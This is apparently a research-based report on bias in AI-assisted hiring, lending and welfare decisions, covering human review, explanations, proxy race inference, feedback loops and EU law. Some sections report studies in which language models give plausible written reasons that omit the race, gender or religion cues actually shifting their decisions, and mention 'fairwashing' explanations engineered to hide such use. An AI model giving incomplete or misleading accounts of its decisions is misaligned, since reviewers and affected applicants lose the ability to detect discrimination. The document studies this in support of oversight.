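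One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". The highlights were genuine, because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and chosen biographies on which both models agreed.

People who saw job-related words rated the procedure's fairness an average of 3.5 out of 5, and people who saw gendered words rated it 2.5. Participants who considered the procedure least fair overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it fairest. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, reports that overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely with gendered words than with job-related ones.

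The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 58.0% with gendered words highlighted and 56.9% with job-related words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. But the highlights changed who suffered from the mistakes. Without them, people mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the male ones. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap to 9.7 points, because people made the mistake less often about women and more often about men. Highlighting job-related words widened it. The participants were no better than before at spotting wrong recommendations, so they were reacting to words that looked suspicious.

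A group-blind model will usually produce the job-related kind of explanation, which in this experiment reassured people and made the outcome less fair.

Expert knowledge does not reliably solve the problem. In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

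Some clinicians in the experiment received advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. This advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have revealed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. The experiment measured diagnostic accuracy rather than gaps between groups, but it tested the same safeguard an employer would rely on.

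These explanations were honest, but Schoeffer and colleagues cite several papers showing that a developer can engineer explanations to conceal a model's use of a protected attribute. The decisions stay the same, while the explanation attributes them to harmless facts. Researchers call this "fairwashing". A reviewer who sees only the explanation cannot detect it.

### Reasons written by language models

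A language model can justify its recommendation, often by writing out its reasoning before it answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite factors that had no influence on the decision, from incomplete ones, which leave out factors that did. Incomplete explanations are the greater problem for a reviewer looking for discrimination, because everything in them may be true.

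Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview applicants, using real CVs with names and other details changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every request included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple test, interview rates were nearly the same across groups. Adding realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

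Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap in one such setting, but the gap returned when the models had to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the written reasoning for references to race or gender, by keyword and with another language model, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length. In a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision on 63 CVs. None of the model's reasoning about those CVs acknowledged either attribute.

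Karvonen and Marks knew which biases to look for, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their program has a language model read sample applications and suggest details that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports an unmentioned bias if the detail shifts decisions significantly but the tested model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

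They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The unmentioned biases shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Gender biases favoured women, and racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The program also found biases that nobody had told it to look for, including one model's preference for job applicants who spoke Spanish and other models' preference for loan applications written in a formal tone.

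Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. A loan officer who read either justification alone would have found it sensible.

Across all 2,500 loan applications, that model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. The reported significance level implies that the decision differed between the two versions of roughly 350 applications, with about 220 differences favouring the minority religion and 130 going against it. Many of these differences must therefore have had another cause, such as randomness in the model's answers. Even someone who sees both versions of an application can't be sure that religion decided that case.

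A model that openly discusses an applicant's background is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes dismissed such details as irrelevant and sometimes counted them in the applicant's favour. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that if a model rejects someone because of an activity associated with a particular group, the program doesn't recognise the activity as a reference to that group. It can therefore miss a proxy for the same reason that a reviewer can.

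These two studies found biases in favour of women, whereas the salary estimates in the work by Keita and colleagues favoured men, so a reviewer can't correct for a hidden bias by guessing its direction. One reason for the difference is that Keita and colleagues also varied the descriptive words in the CVs. When both versions of a CV had the same descriptions, a male name and pronouns still raised the estimate, but only in three of the four models when prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of the four when prompted to act as a senior one. The studies also used different models, most of which developers have since replaced, and salary estimates may be biased differently from interview decisions.

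The wording of a justification isn't a reliable sign of bias either. In the same salary study, models described the female versions as warmer and the male ones as more assertive, but this was largely because they repeated the descriptions in the CVs.

Lenders may also have to tell rejected applicants why they were refused. Earlier tests of language models on mortgages mostly stated the applicant's race outright. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) instead uses proxies for race in matched pairs of real applications, and checks whether they change the stated reasons for refusal as well as the decisions. If the reasons change, two equally qualified applicants could receive different advice on what to improve.

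### Auditing without data on groups

If individual files and explanations can't reveal the bias, someone has to compare groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which. Often nobody has recorded group membership. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, explain that the law may restrict collecting this information, and that people may withhold it because they value their privacy, consider the information irrelevant or fear discrimination.

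US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so regulators and auditors infer it from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, applies Bayes' rule to two figures for each racial group $k$. One is $a_k$, the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group. The other is $b_k$, the share of the whole group that lives in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group $j$ is then

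$$\frac{a_j b_j}{\sum_k a_k b_k}$$

where the sum runs over all groups.

Take an invented surname whose bearers are 50% Black, 45% white and 5% from other groups. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 4 in 1,000 of all Black people in the state, 1 in 1,000 white people and 2 in 1,000 others. The probability that the applicant is Black is

$$\frac{0.50\times4}{0.50\times4+0.45\times1+0.05\times2}=\frac{2}{2.55}\approx 78\%$$

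If the applicant moved to an area with 1 in 1,000 of the state's Black people and 4 in 1,000 of its white people, the probability that the applicant is Black would fall to 21%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would count this person as Black at the first address and white at the second.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true because relatives who share a name often live near each other. Lenders have also had reason to contest the results. In 2013, US regulators used inferred race in a case against the car lender Ally and ordered it to pay borrowers \$80 million. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support such a penalty.

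In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured how far such guesses can mislead an audit. They used records of about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same postal area, with a standard car and a clean driving record. They then compared the premium gaps between racial groups based on stated race with those based on inferred race. Their version of the method also used first names.

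Wrong labels mix the groups together. If $\beta_k$ is the true average for group $k$, $n_{k\to j}$ is the number of its members whom the method labels as group $j$, and $\tilde n_j$ is the total number of people with that label, the average for people labelled $j$ becomes

$$\tilde\beta_j=\frac{\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k}{\tilde n_j}$$

Black voters' premiums were on average \$2.66 a month higher than white voters'. But of the 379,681 people labelled Black, only 73.9% had described themselves as Black, and most of the others were white. By the formula, the average premium for everyone labelled Black is \$2.08 above the true white average. The average for people labelled white is \$0.37 above the true white average, because that group included 140,072 Black voters. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore \$1.71 instead of \$2.66.

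Mixing alone would make every gap look smaller. When Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums with the inferred labels, however, some gaps grew.

| Monthly premium compared with white voters | Stated race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | \$2.04 | \$1.68 | \$1.77 |
| Black | \$2.66 | \$1.71 | \$3.42 |
| Hispanic | \$3.55 | \$2.52 | \$3.32 |
| Others | \$2.53 | \$1.33 | \$2.93 |

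The mistakes were systematic because the method tends to assign people to the most common group in their area. It labels some Black people in mostly white areas as white, and some white people in mostly Black areas as Black, so the inferred label partly measures neighbourhood. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, this puts more people with high premiums under the label "Black" and more people with low premiums under "white". After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap was still larger with inferred race (\$2.27) than with stated race (\$1.74).

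In this dataset, premiums could differ between people only by area, age and gender, so errors linked to neighbourhood probably matter more than they would in a lender's own records. But a real lender's auditor usually has no stated race to compare with, so can't tell whether the inferred gap is too large or too small. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such an audit as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

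### Monitoring the totals

To check for bias more reliably, an employer can ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity on a separate form, where the law permits it, and store the answers where reviewers can't see them. An analyst then uses case numbers to link the answers to the software's recommendations and the decisions at every stage. Xin and colleagues point to a British government proposal in which an independent body holds the data and runs the comparison, so that the company never learns any individual's group.

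The analyst should look at each position separately, because pooling data across positions can hide adverse impact. The analysis should also cover the whole path from application to offer. In the invented figures below, 4,000 women and 4,000 men apply for one kind of job.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shortlists | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 0.80 |
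| Recruiter invites | 320 of 800 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.80 |
| Manager makes an offer | 64 of 320 (20%) | 125 of 500 (25%) | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) | 125 of 4,000 (3.1%) | 0.51 |

Each stage just meets the four-fifths rule, so the software supplier, the recruiter and the manager can each defend their own results. But after all three stages, a woman's chance of an offer is about half a man's. An employer that looked only at the final ratio would know there was a problem but not that all three stages contributed to it.

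The analyst also needs override rates for each group at stages where a person reviews a recommendation, with rejections and rescues counted separately. Most positions attract far fewer than 4,000 applicants, so the employer may have to combine data from several years or similar jobs to get meaningful figures. Individual reviewers will rarely have enough cases for a fair comparison.

Once the totals suggest that the software is the source of bias, an auditor can check individual decisions for it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a program that sets the suspected proxies for group membership in each application to values typical of a favoured group, rescores the application and records the change. In its tests, the individual changes added up to the gap between groups. An employer could use the results to decide which rejections to reopen. The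 method works only for proxies the auditor has thought to include, and nobody can rerun a human reviewer in the same way.

The main objection to collecting data such as ethnicity or religion is privacy. The records can leak, and a later manager may use them in ways applicants never agreed to. The Dutch childcare benefits affair strengthens this objection, since the tax authority kept nationality data it did not need and put nationality into its risk model. Applicants who fear something similar may refuse to answer, and if they fare differently from the rest, the totals will be wrong.

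Not collecting the data protects applicants' privacy less than it seems to. Software can still infer their group from proxies, and an auditor who guesses it from their names and addresses also creates a record they can't easily correct. The Dutch authority used nationality in the scoring itself, whereas monitoring needs only totals. An employer can give the data to an outside body, forbid any other use, publish no figures for very small groups and delete the individual answers after the comparison. These measures reduce the risk of misuse but don't remove it, so the case for collecting the data is strongest where the decisions matter most and the employer is prepared to act on the findings.

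## How reviewed decisions affect later models and later reviewers

Companies train new models on past decisions, so bias in those decisions can carry over to the models. Reviewers who have worked with biased software may also keep making the same mistakes when they work without it.

### What a lender never learns

A lender that approves a loan finds out whether the borrower repays, but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes a model needs to learn from exist only for people whom an earlier decision favoured. Employers have the same problem. Jobindex used candidates' replies for training, but only people its recruiters had contacted could reply. Even among the 1.35 million people contacted during the study by Kaya and Bogers, 71% never replied, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

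A lender that is too pessimistic about a group may never get the evidence that would change its mind, whereas one that is too optimistic will approve the group's applicants, see some of them default and correct itself.

Suppose a lender judges applicants by district and lends wherever it expects at least 90% to repay. In both the north and the south, 92% of applicants would repay, and most southerners belong to an ethnic minority. Among past borrowers, 92 of 100 repaid in the north, but through bad luck only 43 of 50, or 86%, repaid in the south. Two hundred southerners apply in each round. The table shows the share of southerners the lender expects to repay, depending on how it handles their applications. The expected share in the north stays at 92%.

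| What the lender does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all southerners and ignores them in training | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Rejects them all and assumes they would default at twice the expected rate | 86% | 75% | 64% |
| Approves 50 of them at random | 86% | 89% | 90% |

In the first row the gap stays the same, because the lender makes no southern loans and gets no new evidence.

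The second row is a crude form of reject inference, in which lenders estimate the missing outcomes. The lender expects 14% of southerners to default, but doubles this to 28% for rejected applicants because it assumes they are worse risks. This adds 56 assumed defaults to the 7 real ones, for a total of 63 in 250 cases, or 75% repayment. Another round lowers the estimate to 64%, even though no southerner has borrowed anything in the meantime. If the lender instead filled in the outcomes its own model predicted, the estimate would stay at 86% but would seem to rest on 250 cases rather than 50. A third method gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, which can work only if such borrowers exist.

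In the third row, 46 of the 50 random borrowers repay in each round, which is the expected 92%. The estimate reaches 90% in time for the third round, and the lender starts approving southerners as it does everyone else.

Reviewers complicate this because they decide which outcomes the lender sees. If a loan officer approves only southerners with exceptionally secure jobs, those borrowers will repay unusually well. A model without data on job security may then rate southern applicants too highly. The officer's bias then does not carry over into the next model's recommendations, and may even reverse, though the officer can keep overriding them.

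### Overrides as training data

That correction happens only if the model learns from whether borrowers repay. A company may instead train it on reviewers' final decisions, logging each override as a "correction" of the software. The model then learns to predict those decisions, including any bias in them.

In the earlier invented case, the software recommends half of the women and half of the men. Reviewers reject 20% of the recommended women and 10% of the recommended men, and accept 5% of the women and 15% of the men the software did not recommend. Suppose each new model recommends women and men at the rates reviewers accepted them in the previous round, and reviewers keep overriding recommendations at the same rates.

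| Round | Women invited | Men invited | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 54.4% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 0.59 |

The gap grows because reviewers penalise women again in every round for something the model has already taken into account. If $r$ is the share of recommended applicants whom reviewers reject and $u$ the share of the others whom they rescue, a group's rate eventually settles at

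$$\frac{u}{r+u}$$

This is 20% for women and 60% for men. If reviewers never override the software, any gap it starts with stays the same. If $r$ and $u$ are the same for both groups, the gap fades. In the earlier example, the gap that shrank from 20 points to 16 would shrink further to 12.8 and then 10.2.

Reviewers may stop overriding the model once the share of women it recommends matches what they think is right. If so, after one retraining the model would recommend 42.5% of women and 52.5% of men, and the override rate would drop from 12.5% to zero. The model would have learned the reviewers' bias, but a manager might take the drop in overrides as a sign that the software had improved.

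A group-blind model can copy such a pattern only to the extent that its inputs predict group membership, so the loop is most dangerous where biased labels and strong proxies occur together.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives some evidence that repeated training can widen gaps between groups. The researchers trained a language model over several rounds, each time mixing 3,600 fresh, unbiased real examples with biased synthetic ones. Despite the unbiased data, the model recommended fewer and fewer Arabic candidates for hiring, and its salary predictions rose for men and fell for women. However, real reviewers' overrides may be less consistent than the synthetic examples.

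Overrides can also reflect information the model lacks, such as what a caller has just told a child protection worker. A company that discarded every override would lose that information. It could instead store the recommendation, the override, the reviewer's reason and the eventual outcome separately, and count an override as a correction only when the outcome supports it.

### Hiring over 40 rounds

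Selective labels can create a bias even when the past data contain none. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that people can form false stereotypes just by seeking rewards, because they repeat whatever worked first and don't find out how the alternatives would have done.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had language models play a hiring game from the same line of research. The model advises the mayor of an invented city with four groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one candidate from each group. The model picks a candidate, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. It learns nothing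 about the other three. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

The vacancies are of four types, represented by jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. To measure how far a model sorts the groups into different types of job, Wu and colleagues take the share $p_j$ of a group's hires that fall into each type $j$ and calculate

$$2+\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j\log_2 p_j$$

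They then average this over groups and runs. The result is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four job types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if each group gets only one. Random hiring gives 0.25 rather than 0, because such a small number of hires rarely spreads out evenly.

People who had played the game in an earlier psychology experiment scored 0.84. The leading models Wu and colleagues tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human score, at 0.89 when it reasoned step by step. Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly, though developers have since released newer models. Which group got which jobs varied from run to run, so the invented names probably did not cause the sorting.

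The score measures what kind of job each group gets, not how many, so a model could hire all four groups equally often and still score 2. Sorting also didn't lower the models' success rate, since every candidate was equally likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a version in which each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each type. The models were right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

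Making the output more random had little effect for most models. Relevant facts about individuals helped more. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the average score by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The most effective remedy was a bonus that shrank each time the model hired from a group it had already hired for that job. With this bonus, most models scored below the random level, but the result is less impressive because the bonus rewards almost exactly what the score measures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus could also lead to worse hires if groups did differ in how well they suited the jobs.

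No reviewer took part in this loop, so the study doesn't show whether one would have interrupted it. A reviewer approving one hire at a time would have had little reason to object, since about nine in ten recommendations were successful. The models also received each result immediately, whereas an employer may wait months to find out whether a new employee performs well.

### What reviewers learn from the software

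In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

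The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If labels are unrelated to the faces but 53% of them are "more sad", the most accurate guess is always "more sad". A model that Glickman and Sharot trained on such labels gave that answer every time. When they introduced the same 3-point tilt into otherwise correct labels, the model's bias stayed at 3 points. Inconsistent ratings by managers could have a similar effect on a hiring model.

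Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. They started with no overall bias, but their first answers drifted from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. The average change from their starting point was large, at 0.84 standard deviations. There was no significant drift when participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's. Participants' beliefs about the source explained part of this difference, since those who saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person reached only 55%.

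In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. Advice that was about 25 percentage points too high made their own estimates more biased, while accurate advice made their estimates more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate advice had influenced them more.

The experiment closest to hiring showed participants pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% of the time after. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

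Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they showed only that a bias can pass from people to a model and back to people once. They did not train a second model on data from the people the first had influenced, so they did not show that the bias keeps growing. They also leave open how long the change in people lasts.

### When the advice stops

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people who had received biased advice from software kept making the same errors after the advice was removed. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy by judging which of two colours was more common. The simulated software was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind, with a 40 to 60 colour split. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people with the advice misjudged an average of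 2.2 of ten such samples, compared with 0.7 for people without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

In the second phase of two further experiments, people who had received advice worked alone. The same researchers later repeated the test with a group that never received advice and another that read a warning beforehand (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*). The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the advice was wrong.

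| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | Advice, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | Advice, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then advice | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | Advice, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | Advice with a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had received advice kept making its mistakes after it stopped. In the 2023 experiments, they also tended to apply the error to new samples split 50 to 50, which the software had never advised them on. Doing the task alone first did not protect people, since those who had made almost no mistakes began making them as soon as the advice appeared. Noticing that the software could be wrong was not enough either, since 81% of participants in that experiment had noticed.

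Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either learned the software's rule or needed time to resume careful checking. The second explanation would be less worrying for employers, because the errors should soon disappear. Participants worked alone immediately after the advice stopped, so the results can't show whether they would have recovered by the next day. They also judged coloured squares rather than people, so there was no prejudice for the advice to reinforce. For evidence from real work, the 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

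The evidence for the warning, which stated that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, is weaker than the 2026 paper's title implies. In the 243-person experiment, it made little difference while people were receiving advice. Afterwards, the error rate was 15% among those who had read the warning, 24% among those who had received advice without the warning, and 6% among those who had never had advice. The 15% rate was not significantly different from either of the other two. In an earlier experiment with 198 people, those who read the warning made significantly fewer errors overall.

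### Ways to break the loop

In the lending example, the lender corrected its mistake by approving some applicants at random. It could limit its losses by choosing these applicants from just below its usual cut-off. If the 86% estimate had been right, each round's 50 random loans would have produced 7 defaults, two more than the lender's limit of 10% allowed. In hiring, the bonus for unusual applicants in *Hiring as Exploration* serves the same purpose, though it isn't random. Random decisions are harder to justify when a mistake hurts someone. Borrowers who default suffer too, and no agency should ignore reports of child abuse at random to improve its data.

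Differences between reviewers can provide similar evidence without an experiment if the company assigns cases to them at random. Suppose a strict loan officer approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 25 default, and a lenient one approves 700 of another 1,000, of whom 49 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 borrowers account for 24 defaults, a rate of 12%. The lender can use this to estimate the default rate among applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve, and can calculate it separately for each demographic group. It still learns nothing about applicants whom both officers would reject.

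Sometimes an organisation can find out what happened to the people it turned down. Credit records may show whether rejected applicants repaid a loan from another lender, but the applicants another lender approved are probably the safer ones. If every lender uses a similar model, few rejected applicants will get a loan elsewhere. The child protection trial in Colorado had better data, because hospital records covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

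An employer can detect changes in reviewers by hiding the recommendation in a small random sample of cases and tracking the gap between groups in those decisions. Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see each recommendation also reveals these changes, but may not prevent them. Participants in the faces experiment answered first every time and still picked up the model's bias.

The employer should start collecting these unassisted judgements before it introduces the software, because reviewers who have already used it may have learned to repeat its mistakes. If it has to train the next model on human decisions, unassisted ones are also safer because they are less likely to repeat the last model's advice. Unassisted judgements can still be unfair, though. If recruiters favoured men before the software arrived, returning to their old judgements would restore that bias.

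## What the law asks of human review and of data on protected groups

Organisations are legally responsible for unlawful discrimination whether software, a reviewer or both made the decision. Other laws apply only if software played a large enough part, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer achieves nothing. Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2018 that fully and partly automated decisions often carry similar risks of discrimination, although some legal rules treat them differently.

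### Decisions based solely on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known rule of this type. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

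Under the three exceptions in Article 22, an organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't apply if a human reviewer takes a real part before the decision. If software decides alone under a contract or with consent, the organisation has to provide a reviewer afterwards for anyone who asks.

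Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidance adopted in 2018, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and an authority enforcing it has to find out what the reviewer actually did.

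### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a related way around Article 22. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

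Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The Court held that calculating a score could meet these conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies.

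The Court also worried that people would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't have the information. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A company can't refuse to give that explanation simply by calling the procedure and principles trade secrets.

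According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose staff took part in decisions but nearly always followed the score. But the result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave, and with a different finding the same score might not count as a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The relevant fact is how often a low score leads to refusal, and a bank's overall override rate can hide it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 100 of them get a low score, and loan officers refuse 97 of those. The officers also refuse 300 of the 900 people with acceptable scores. They override the score in 303 cases, or 30%, which looks like active review. But a low score still leads to refusal 97% of the time, so it is decisive for those applicants.

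The judgment is less clear about a company that scores people and reviews the scores itself. The Court was worried about a gap that arises when one company holds the explanation for a person's score and another makes the final choice. An employer that ranks applicants with its own software does both, so it can't send them elsewhere for an explanation. Still, software would play a determining role in the Polish job centres, where clerks overrode under 1% of profiles, and arguably also when it ranks a CV too low for any recruiter to see.

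The judgment also quotes a German rule on proxies, which at that time banned credit scores based only on address data and required companies to notify people before using their address. A lender that scored people only on whether they lived in district N would have broken the ban, but it could have complied by adding one other fact, even if the district still largely determined the score.

Article 22 could change under a wider package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission has proposed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a first compromise draft among member states had dropped this change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026.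 The European Parliament then still had to agree its own position before the two could negotiate. The transatlantic business group EACCNY notes that the existing rules stay in force until the negotiations finish.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whether or not a human takes part in a decision. It classes some uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and eligibility for public benefits, and requires human oversight of the software used for them. It divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is, in essence, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the deployer uses it.

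Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

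These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

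If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the relevant deadline, it may keep supplying that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. An employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking product in 2028 that was not designed for effective oversight. The preamble specifies that a significant design change ends this exemption, but not whether retraining on new data counts as one.

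The amendment also weakened a duty that directly affects reviewers. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators justified the change by saying that a strict duty burdened smaller companies in particular.

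Even when Article 14 applies, an authority may find it hard to show that a company has broken it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question how anyone can enforce the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. A provider might point to a warning on the screen and a page in the manual as evidence that it has complied. Automation bias also depends on workload and on how the deployer organises the work, which the provider doesn't control. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

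That research gives little support to relying on warnings alone. The warning in the European Commission's experiment had no detectable effect on reviewers. Huang and Hooker cite a 2024 study by Rhue in which people anchored on biased scores from emotion-recognition software even after being told explicitly about its fairness problems. An authority could be more effective if it asked for evidence of what reviewers do, such as how often they catch errors deliberately planted in a sample of cases. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test.

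### Using sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR restricts the data that an organisation needs to compare groups. It generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list. Jobindex, which stopped asking job seekers for their age and gender, would need an ordinary legal basis to start again, but not an exception to this prohibition. Ethnicity data is much harder to use lawfully because it does require an exception. Since the prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, it probably also applies to an auditor who guesses ethnicity from names.

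The exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which already applies. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, may do the same, but only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

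All of them have to meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
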